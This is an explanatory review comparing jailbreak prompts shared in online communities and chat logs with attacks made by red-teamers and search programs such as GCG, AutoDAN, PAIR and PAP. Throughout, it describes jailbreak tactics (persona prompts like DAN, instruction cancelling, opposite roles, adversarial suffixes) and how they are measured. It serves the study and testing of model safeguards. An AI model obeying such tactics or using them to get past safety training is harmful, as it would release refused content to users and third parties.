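# Jailbreak prompts from online communities compared with attacks made by researchers

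## Where jailbreak prompts come from

A jailbreak prompt is text meant to make a language model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with a weapon, mostly by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer. The training leaves gaps, and rewording a request is sometimes enough to get an answer. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) trace the name to older software, where hackers reverse-engineered a system to gain privileges that its maker had withheld.

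Users began trading jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Academics, AI companies and government institutes have since written, bought and generated their own, so anyone testing a model today has more than one source of prompts.

### The request and the tactics around it

Most jailbreak prompts have two parts, a request and one or more tactics. In a harmless example, a publisher has trained its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. The request is "How does this novel end?" A tactic is anything the writer adds or changes to get the chatbot to answer, such as giving it a persona, framing the question as fiction, or encoding the question.

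Researchers separate the attack from the harmful request in slightly different ways. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as an exploit and a payload strung together. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack as a transformation τ that turns a base harmful prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). The second definition is more general because it also covers encoding, where the attacker rewrites the request itself and there is no separate exploit to remove.

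When the tactics can be separated cleanly from the request, they form a template, a reusable text with a gap into which any request can go. Liu and colleagues use the term "jailbreak prompt" only for the template. Researchers like templates because they produce many queries from very little writing. Liu and colleagues put 40 prohibited questions into each of 78 templates from a public website and ran every combination five times on each of two models, for a total of 31,200 queries. A template that works for nearly any request is a universal jailbreak. Other prompts have no gap because the writer has built the whole text around one question. Piet and colleagues exclude those because they require more resources and can't be reused. They believe most jailbreaks in circulation are universal. That may be right, but one of their two sources of jailbreaks was a website that collected only templates,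 so it could hardly have included counterexamples.

Separating requests from tactics matters when comparing two collections of jailbreak prompts, because the collections can differ in either or both. If one succeeds more often, its writers may simply have asked for milder things.

### Four sources and their filters

Jailbreak prompts come from four sources: people who post templates for strangers to copy, people who want one answer for themselves, paid professionals, and search algorithms. The categories "users" and "researchers" are too coarse to capture the differences between these sources. Prompts from all four are filtered in some way before researchers see them.

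Community-shared prompts are those that users post for others on forums, chat servers or prompt-sharing sites. For the publisher's chatbot, a post might describe a librarian who has never heard of spoilers, tell the chatbot to play her, and end with a blank for the title of any book. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak prompt. Of these, 79% had done so only once, while a core of 28 accounts kept sharing prompts for more than 100 days. The writers are unpaid, but they get votes, an audience and a working prompt. They target whatever version of the product, usually ChatGPT, is live that week.

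Jailbreak collections are selected partly by online users and partly by researchers. On JailbreakChat, where Liu and colleagues got their 78 templates, submissions went through brief vetting, then logged-in users voted them up or down, and the page ranked them by net votes. Piet and colleagues later sampled templates in proportion to those votes, so the most popular ones appear many times in their data. Shen and colleagues instead took posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks, extracted the prompts, checked them by hand, and ended with 1,405 jailbreak prompts out of 15,140. A prompt that failed, or that its author didn't label, had little chance of reaching either collection. Both collections stop in December 2023. JailbreakChat is now defunct, and Reddit banned its main jailbreaking forum in December 2025, when it had over 229,000 users, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025).

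Logged user prompts are prompts that people typed into a chatbot for their own purposes and that later appeared in a released log. For example, a reader co-writing a story with the publisher's chatbot might, a few messages in, have a character turn to the novel's last page. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of similar size. The users' reward was the free access and the answer itself.

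Almost none of those million conversations are jailbreaks, so researchers usually start by searching for messages that an automatic tool flags as toxic. Zhao and colleagues ran two such tools over the users' messages. One flagged 8.12% of them and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Manual checks suggested that most of the messages flagged by only one tool were in fact toxic, so researchers who rely on a single tool miss a good part of the material. These tools also detect toxic content rather than attempts to get round a refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) therefore sent the flagged prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. This removed every prompt that failed against that model, so the sample can't be used to measure how often users fail.

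Many of the jailbreak prompts in the WildChat logs are exact copies of texts that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues found that the seven most prominent occur 9,845 times in total. One of them accounts for 3,903 of those occurrences, which came from only 211 users. Logs therefore record which shared prompts people used, as well as the prompts they wrote themselves.

Expert red-team prompts come from people who are recruited, paid or offered a prize to break a model. (The term comes from military exercises, in which the red team plays the enemy.) Anthropic, for example, invited independent jailbreakers to attack its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, protected by a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It gave them ten forbidden queries and offered prize money for a universal attack, meaning one prompt that got the model to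 answer all ten in detail.

Prize rules affect both which prompts are collected and how people write them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on detail and accuracy. In an earlier round, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, each additional answer multiplied the reward by 1.05 if it had at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and OpenAI (2026) has since doubled the top reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. These rules favour general, thorough prompts, whatever their length. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could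 win the money by finding a shorter one. The same people might well produce two very different collections of prompts if they entered both kinds of contest.

Both companies require secrecy from their participants, so outsiders see these prompts only if the company releases them or publishes research that uses them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) is a rare example of such research. It uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, red-teamers at the British and American government institutes, and published papers. Nineteen of them encode the exchange in a cipher.

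The fourth source is automated attacks, in which a program writes the prompt and the only reward is a score. In one kind, a numerical search repeatedly alters a string of characters and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The question about the novel's ending would then be followed by symbols that no person would type. In another kind, a second language model drafts a prompt and revises it after a refusal. Numerical search generally needs access to the model's internal workings, so researchers tend to run it on a freely downloadable model and then try the results on closed ones, which they call a transfer attack.

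An automatic success score determines which of these prompts are kept, and the score is sometimes wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose scorer counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as successes, until the researchers removed those replies. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that nonsense strings produce confused replies that scorers misclassify as compliance, which would inflate the measured success rate of this source in particular.

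### Cases that straddle the line

Plenty of prompts fit two of these descriptions. Public competitions are the largest example. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes to almost 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls them expert red-teamers, but a public contest can attract hobbyists who post on Reddit as easily as professionals. The targets were AI agents, which are models that act through tools. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, which are closely related to jailbreak prompts but are hidden in material that the agent reads. The boundary between hobbyists and professionals was even less clear in the early days, when formal red teams barely existed. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), researchers interviewed 28 people who broke models on purpose and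 found that they had all sorts of jobs.

Bug bounties also blur the line between community prompts and researchers' attacks. Anthropic lists a single legitimate channel for reporting already public jailbreaks among its programme's aims, so people can submit templates from forums. Crucible, the platform behind *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), collects both manual and automated attacks. Annotators for *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) needed a separate label for entries that relied mainly on ready-made strings from an optimisation program, even though the challenge was meant only for handwritten prompts.

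Some programs build attacks from users' work. AutoDAN, a well-known search method, starts with human-written jailbreak prompts and evolves variants from them. WildTeaming mines tactics from chat logs and has a language model combine them, and *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) puts the resulting public collection at over 13,000 tactics. The least bad rule is to classify a prompt by who or what produced its final wording, and to record its origins. AutoDAN's output then counts as an automated attack even though a person wrote the first draft. The drawback is that a tactic users invented can be counted as the researchers' simply because a program used it.

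### Attack success rate and benchmarks

The usual measure of a jailbreak prompt is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the forbidden answer. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, and an attempt counts as successful when any of K independent tries works, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%.

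Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the established one had only one. They then took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and gave them, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an open model with a reputation for caution. When they asked each one fifty times, with sampling set to be very random, the success rate was 83%. The other study's best jailbreak had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

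The judge's errors matter as much. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. The measured success rate will average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These rates result if TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. The same thing can happen between two sources of prompts on one system, so using one judge for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

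A single event can have several success rates, depending on what is counted. In the Gray Swan competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The average rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate was 100% when counted by whether anyone ever got a given model to misbehave in a given way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different models or one model before and after a change. Some benchmarks fix only the requests and let the tester choose the tactics. HarmBench, which much of the work on automated attacks uses to report results, can be used this way. Others fix finished attacks. For example, Gray Swan and its partners kept 4,700 of the competition's successful attacks that had also passed a stricter judge. Either kind of benchmark can have flawed requests. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included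 tips for adult dating apps, and they judged only one of the ten requests under "Political Activities" to be a clear breach of OpenAI's policy.

A benchmark's builder has to choose a source of tactics, and capable teams choose differently. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their dataset because they considered them rarer, costlier and harder for an ordinary attacker to use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* relied mainly on experienced red-teamers and argues that earlier work had leaned on academic attacks. The requests also differ between sources. Of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual, while the questions in the two companies' current bounties are about biology. The choice of source for tactics is a matter of convenience if the sources contain much the same ones, but if each contains tactics that the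 other lacks, a model can pass a test built from one and still fail against the other. The builder then needs to know which tactics differ.

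## The case for testing with prompts that users wrote

Some researchers favor testing models with jailbreak tactics taken from users. They argue that a safety test should resemble the traffic a deployed model receives, and that users, who are numerous and have varied goals, invent tactics that researchers wouldn't think of.

These claims need different evidence, because a test could closely match real traffic without containing anything new, and a single prompt from an obscure chat server could introduce a new tactic without reflecting typical use.

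Shen and colleagues give three reasons for studying community-shared prompts. The prompts are public, so more people can use them and the potential harm is greater. They work as written, without a search program. Automated attacks also often start from them, so studying users' prompts helps prepare for studying the programs that generate those attacks. The last reason is also an argument against testing with users' prompts separately, because if the programs build on users' tactics, a test made of automated attacks would already include some of them.

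*WildTeaming at Scale* puts more weight on discovery. It criticises standard red-teaming for relying on a small team of experts, exploring a narrow range of risks and not changing as models improve. Chat users were "not specifically instructed to break the system". A hired tester knows the target and usually the scoring rule, and works towards both, while someone who wants a chatbot to finish a story tries things until one works. But users' requests also have a narrow range. Most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, so users may vary more in how they ask than in what they ask for.

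### What users posted in 2023

The main evidence about community-shared prompts comes from JailbreakHub, a collection that Shen and colleagues built. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and draws on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chats that people join through an invite link), three prompt-sharing services and two existing datasets.

Of the collection's 1,405 jailbreak prompts, 509 come from prompt-sharing services, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from datasets. FlowGPT, a site where users post and tag prompts, supplied 405 of the 509. Jailbreak prompts make up 9.3% of the whole collection, but this share doesn't measure how common jailbreaking was, because it depends on where the researchers looked and what they kept. For example, they kept only jailbreak prompts from r/ChatGPT, a general forum with 2.3 million accounts, which yielded 176 prompts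 from more than 163,000 posts.

Three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the others to check the users' own labels. They agreed almost perfectly with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.925), but this doesn't show how often they agreed with the users.

Piet and colleagues later sorted the material more strictly. They began with 3,219 prompts from JailbreakHub, a set not identical to the 1,405, and had 2,674 left after removing duplicates. Only 866 were standalone universal jailbreaks, and another 72 were universal jailbreaks with a request already attached. The rest included jailbreaks for one specific use (such as a particular role-play), bare harmful requests, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes explaining how to use a prompt. A benchmark that used the whole collection would therefore include many items that aren't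 jailbreaks.

Many posts were also variants of one another. To group them, Shen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance between prompts, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, which kept 0.457% of all possible links. An algorithm then found 131 sets of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 sets, so the number doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues call these sets "communities", although the members are prompts and not people.

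This method groups prompts by wording. A persona prompt rewritten from scratch goes in a different group even though it uses the same tactic, and one group can combine several tactics. The 131 groups are therefore closer to families of related text than to distinct tactics.

Shen and colleagues describe the eleven largest groups, each with at least nine prompts. The earliest and most widespread, Basic, contains the original DAN ("do anything now") prompt and its close variants. These give ChatGPT a new character and repeatedly state that the character has no rules. Advanced prompts are more than twice as long and combine several tactics: they cancel earlier instructions, invoke a privileged mode, misstate what information the model can access, and instruct it to invent an answer if it has no real one. Guidelines prompts replace the developer's instructions with new ones. Prompts in the Start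 Prompt group use a distinctive opening to set the model's behaviour, and those in the Exception group state that the usual ethical rules don't apply to the conversation.

The other groups rely more on voice and setting. Toxic demands profanity in every sentence, and Anarchy tends to draw out amoral answers. Opposite creates two roles, one that answers normally and one that always contradicts the first. With the publisher's chatbot, the first role would refuse to reveal the novel's ending and the second would have to reveal it. Virtualization sets up a fictional world and puts the other tactics inside it, Narrative asks for the answer as a story, and the last group is called Fictional. The eleven groups' tactics overlap a good deal, and most change either who the model is supposed to be or which rules are supposed to apply.

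The many small groups therefore matter to the claim about discovery. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small group involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, while a large one involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copy and vary prompts that work, and that prompts that fail to spread soon disappear. Yet in their tests, a sample of prompts from outside the eleven large groups did nearly as well as prompts from inside them, so popularity is a poor guide to which prompts a tester can ignore.

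The first Basic prompt appeared on the forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord servers about a month later. Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Until August, Reddit and Discord accounted for between 62% and 100% of jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and two of the eleven groups, Exception and Narrative, appeared only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to package a prompt with a model and release the two as a service, while using the forums more for promotion.

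That may be so, but the researchers followed a fixed list of six Discord servers, and three of them yielded no prompts after September. Some of the apparent shift could come from users moving to servers that weren't on the list.

In comments on Anarchy prompts, some Discord users explicitly asked others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Anarchy took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the delay was deliberate. They found the servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 with the most members, so they would have missed a small server, one with an unrelated name, or a private group of friends. The prompts that users guard most closely are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, and they may well be the ones that keep working.

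Nearly four in five of the accounts shared a jailbreak prompt only once, from which Shen and colleagues infer that most contributors were amateurs, whose prompts may not be reliable. Some of these accounts could also have belonged to people reposting prompts they had found, or to people who used different accounts on different sites. One Discord account refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts on three servers over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Few other users seem to have moved to newer models. On FlowGPT, where users had to say which model a prompt was for, 90% of jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for GPT-4.

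Having hundreds of occasional contributors helps the claim about discovery, even if many of them were copying. The claim about realism has less support, because a post shows that somebody thought a prompt was worth sharing but doesn't show how often anyone sent it.

### Mining chat logs for tactics

Chat logs contain the prompts people sent, but nobody has labelled the tactics in them. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a procedure for finding those tactics in two logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

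The researchers started with single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model replies. They kept a conversation if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the message or the reply, because the tool sometimes misses harmful requests that are subtly worded. Using only single turns makes the tactics easier to extract, but it excludes anyone who works up to a request gradually, such as the reader co-writing a story with the publisher's chatbot.

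The next step was a filter that kept only prompts that could draw a harmful reply from Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model. It was meant to remove plain requests with no tactic in them, on the assumption that even this model would refuse those. But in the same team's later experiments, a 7B model trained on the original Tulu2 data mix answered 20.8% of a set of plain harmful requests, so some of the 16,850 prompts that passed the filter are probably plain requests too.

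The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 "seed" tactics. Many are familiar from JailbreakHub, such as assigning a persona, cancelling earlier instructions, or contrasting a good bot with a bad one. Others include replacing sensitive words with code names, burying the request inside another task, and telling the model not to apologise.

GPT-4 then used the remaining prompts to extend the list. For each prompt, it wrote a simple version containing only the core request and compared this with the user's full prompt to identify the tactics the user had added. It used the seed tactics where they fitted and proposed new ones otherwise. For each tactic, it had to pick out the relevant passage, explain why the tactic applied, and define the tactic if it was new.

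GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same tactic, so the researchers removed duplicates by comparing definitions. They turned each definition into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and clustered embeddings that were close together, with a threshold of 0.75. This left about 5,700 clusters.

The weak point is the comparison between the simple request and the full prompt. If a user politely asks the publisher's chatbot for a long, funny scene in which a librarian describes the novel's last page to a friend, GPT-4 might reduce this to "How does this novel end?" and then list the fictional setting, humour, length and politeness as tactics. But the user may simply have wanted a funny scene. The researchers describe the full prompt to GPT-4 as a strategic revision of the simple one, although GPT-4 itself wrote the simple one afterwards, so almost any difference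 between the two can be mistaken for a tactic.

The seed list has the same problem. It includes asking politely, asking for a particular style, and making a rare harmful request. It's a stretch to count politeness as something users devised to defeat a safeguard, though it may well affect whether a model complies, and a tester might want to know that.

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that the procedure found some tactics nobody had systematically documented before, including putting a content warning before the harmful material, assigning blame if the model doesn't comply, and hiding the harm in humour. The content warning is perhaps the best example for people who favour testing with prompts that users wrote. An expert trying to get past a filter probably wouldn't think to start by announcing that what follows is offensive, but someone used to posting fiction online might do it out of habit.

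### How logged prompts differ from posted ones

People write posts for strangers to reuse, so posts are a better source than logs for finding out which templates were in circulation. Logged prompts include the user's actual request, which makes logs more useful for studying how often people used the templates and what they wanted.

Length may be another difference. In JailbreakHub, the average jailbreak prompt has 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times as many as an ordinary shared prompt. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have added more text as old versions stopped working, but Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

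In conversation logs, however, jailbreaks look much like ordinary chats. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 90% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and the rest included conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats on twelve measures, including vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the average difference was 0.016. The largest was 0.20, for length in words. In WildChat, the complexity of users' messages stayed much the same over time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much above normal conversation.

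If they are right, a realistic test would consist largely of ordinary messages. But they define a jailbreak by its result. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if an automatic tool scores both sides as toxic, and as a failed one if it scores only the user's side as toxic. By this definition, someone who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return has jailbroken it, while a polite, well-disguised request for malware would probably count as normal. The study is good evidence that toxic chats resemble other chats, but much weaker evidence on whether the prompts in which users employ tactics are simple.

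The people in the logs may also be unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's free access, with no account and without ChatGPT's normal rate limits, might have attracted people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. It also cites research which found that power users dominated WildChat more than they did a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs.

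An excess of people pushing boundaries is useful to researchers looking for new tactics, but it makes the log a worse estimate of normal traffic. The log probably also includes too few people planning serious crimes, since they have a good reason to avoid a chatbot that announces it may publish their conversations.

### The communities and collections since 2023

Neither study has data from 2025. JailbreakHub's data runs to the end of 2023, and the million-conversation WildChat release covers 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A test built from these prompts may not reflect what people send to current models, even if it accurately reflects what they sent then.

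Repeating Shen and colleagues' survey would now be harder. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. Reddit has since banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which supplied 225 of JailbreakHub's 425 Reddit prompts when it had only about 13,500 accounts. PiunikaWeb reports that Reddit cited its rule against interfering with normal use of the site, and that members had no warning. The social network X changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and users who break the rule may lose their accounts.

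PiunikaWeb reported within hours of the ban that displaced Reddit users were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. A report that early can't show where people eventually settled. If many stayed on Discord, newer prompts are now behind the invite links that limited the original survey, and a public collection would miss more of them than it did in 2023.

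A newer log, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 1 August 2025, and its newest model is GPT-4.1-mini, according to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). Researchers commonly use the non-toxic version, which has 3.2 million conversations and omits 1.54 million toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). That version lacks much of what a jailbreak study needs, so anyone looking for jailbreaks would have to work from the full collection.

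Not all of the remaining traffic was typed by people. *A paradox of AI fluency* estimates that more than 200,000 transcripts came from what was probably someone's automated agent using the service for free. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many prompts that filled in identical templates for tasks such as translation. In the user-simulator study, removing English conversations with heavily repeated wording reduced the set from about a million to 248,000. These findings don't show whether toxic conversations are as repetitive, but researchers can no longer assume that a message in a public chat log came from a person.

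Newer collections of jailbreak prompts mostly reuse older ones. Shen and colleagues planned to update JailbreakHub twice a year, but *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) still used the original 1,405 prompts, along with 78 templates from Liu and colleagues. *SoK* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, a much larger collection of 445,752 prompts from 48 sources. These prompts came from datasets that accompanied earlier research on attacks and defences, and the "jailbreak" label also covers harmful requests that use no tactic. But JailbreakDB marks which prompts use a tactic and has a source label for each entry, so a tester could separate users' prompts from researchers' attacks wherever that label identifies the original collection.

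## The case for attacks made by researchers and programs

Other researchers prefer to test models with attacks that specialists write or programs generate. They treat jailbreaking as a security problem, so they worry more about the most capable user than the typical one. If one reader gets the publisher's chatbot to reveal the novel's ending and posts it online, it matters little that thousands of others failed.

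*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives a strict version of this view. A defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how it works and has no artificial limit on computing power. Passing this test shows that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed, but it doesn't prove the defence secure, because someone may find a better attack later.

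The argument is strongest where one success could do lasting harm. A usable answer about a biological weapon matters even if only one person in a million can get it. It's weaker for sexual content, where the harm depends more on how many people succeed.

People who hold this view also distrust public prompts, because developers can read forums too. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested AIM, the most popular template on JailbreakChat. It worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, and on none against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. That wouldn't explain the result for Llama 2, which OpenAI doesn't make. Llama 2 may simply be more cautious in general, since it refused more than 60% of the harmless requests in the same study.

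Programs also make it easier to compare models under controlled conditions. Researchers can run one program on every model with the same requests and the same number of tries, but they can't ask the Reddit users of 2023 to attack this year's models under those conditions. They can also send an old template to every model, as Liu and colleagues did on a small scale, but the template's wording stays fixed, while many programs write new text for each target.

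### How the programs search

Most automated attacks run in a loop. The program generates some prompts, scores them, and uses the best ones to generate more. The methods differ in which part of the prompt they change and what feedback they use, and these choices largely determine what the text looks like.

The best-known numerical search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the request alone and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that needn't mean anything. The aim is a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. If x is the request, s the suffix and y an agreeable opening, the program tries to minimise the loss

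L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to that opening. For the publisher's chatbot, y might be "Sure, here is how the novel ends".

GCG gets its feedback from inside the model. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the input, as a rough guide to which tokens to replace. The guide is rough because a token can't change by a tiny amount, so the program also runs the model on many candidate replacements and compares the actual losses. This is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at 20 minutes per prompt on a specialised chip, for a fairly small model.

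The program can also look for one suffix that works on several requests and models at once. Zou and colleagues found such suffixes using open models, then tried them on closed ones. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, an open model used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's output. When Chao and colleagues later transferred suffixes from Vicuna, the success rates were 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. They used newer versions of both models, a separate suffix for each request and a stricter judge, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

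A simpler attack related to GCG puts the request in a handwritten template and alters a suffix at random, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This random search needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its gradients. Chao and colleagues found that it had the highest average success rate of the attacks they tested, with 90% on Llama 2 compared with 3% for GCG.

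AutoDAN starts with human-written prompts and evolves them through a genetic search. It scores each prompt by how probable it makes a compliant reply, recombines parts of the best ones, and has a language model reword them. After several generations, the text still reads much like a long forum prompt.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model, the attacker, revises its prompt using the target's reply and a score. The method only needs to send messages and read replies. In tests by Chao and colleagues, it used an average of 34 queries against Vicuna, compared with 256,000 for GCG. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker writes several revisions at each step, and the method drops those that have strayed from the request or scored badly and continues from the rest. Both methods produce ordinary prose, often with an invented reason for the request.

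PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites the request with techniques that people use to persuade one another. With the publisher's chatbot, a rewrite might claim that a literacy charity needs the ending for its reading guide. PAP can work without feedback from the target because researchers listed the persuasive techniques in advance.

Rainbow Teaming searches for attacks that are varied as well as successful. It keeps a grid of prompts, where the rows might be kinds of harm and the columns styles of attack. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a particular cell, and the new version replaces the cell's current prompt if a judge finds that it draws a more harmful reply. The output is a collection of attacks, whereas many other methods stop at the first success.

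Success rates alone don't show this difference. *WildTeaming at Scale* therefore measured how often a method could find one, two, three, four or five distinct successful attacks on the same request, and averaged the five rates. A method that always finds exactly one attack scores 20%. AutoDAN scored between 19% and 20% on the four open models tested with it, although its ordinary success rates were around 90%. PAIR scored between 60% and 65% on the same models, and WildTeaming's own method between 87% and 89%. The team designed the measure to show its method's advantage, but AutoDAN's inability to find a second attack is still a limitation for anyone trying to find a model's full range of weaknesses.

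### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardised

By early 2024 there were many automated attacks, but researchers had little basis for ranking them. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers had tested attacks in at least nine different ways and rarely compared the same methods. With the judges then in use, even changing the length of the target's reply could shift the success rate by up to 30%.

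Some of those judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting any reply as a success unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which included apologies and the words "illegal" and "OpenAI". A paragraph about gardening would therefore count as a successful jailbreak, while a fully compliant answer that used the word "illegal" would count as a failure. When Chao and colleagues compared this kind of judge with human labels on 300 replies, it agreed with the labels 56% of the time.

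HarmBench standardises the requests, the reply length and the judge. Of its 510 harmful requests, 110 include an image and another 100 come with background material, such as details about a person, that makes them more specific. A team member used a search engine to look for answers to some of these 100 and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from an older set, AdvBench. HarmBench also reserves most of its requests for final testing, and developers of attacks and defences mustn't tune their methods on them.

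For most requests, the benchmark uses a language model trained to judge whether the target did what was asked or clearly tried to. Faulty malware can count as a success because the benchmark measures whether the target refuses, not how skilled it is. The team tested candidate judges on difficult cases, including replies that begin with a refusal and then comply. They then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, so testing with a single method could be badly misleading.

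JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The harmless ones show whether a defence simply refuses everything. Researchers can adapt an attack to a defence, but are asked to submit the prompts they used so that others can rerun the evaluation. They also can't use the benchmark's judge inside their attacks, because a program could then learn to fool the judge.

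Comparisons within one study are much fairer when the methods share the same requests, target settings and judge, because then mainly the attacks differ. Comparisons between studies remain risky. On Vicuna, PAIR scored 94% in *WildTeaming at Scale*, 69% in JailbreakBench and 19% in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024). The first and last studies used the same judge and drew their requests from HarmBench, but one used a smaller version of Vicuna and the other gave every model a safety instruction.

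The two benchmarks also use different judges, and studies have reached opposite results about which is more accurate. Chao and colleagues, who made JailbreakBench, found that its judge agreed with people 91% of the time and HarmBench's 78%. On a different set of 2,000 replies, Boreiko and colleagues found 84% agreement for JailbreakBench's judge and 92% for HarmBench's. The first test included many harmless exchanges that looked harmful, which HarmBench's judge often got wrong.

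### Unreadable suffixes and the fluency limit

The obvious objection to GCG is that nobody writes prompts like the ones it produces. Researchers measure how unnatural a text is with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. A perplexity of 9 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful GCG prompts had perplexities between about 2,270 and 4,270. AutoDAN's were around 13, PAIR's between 9 and 10, and WildTeaming's between 8 and 9.

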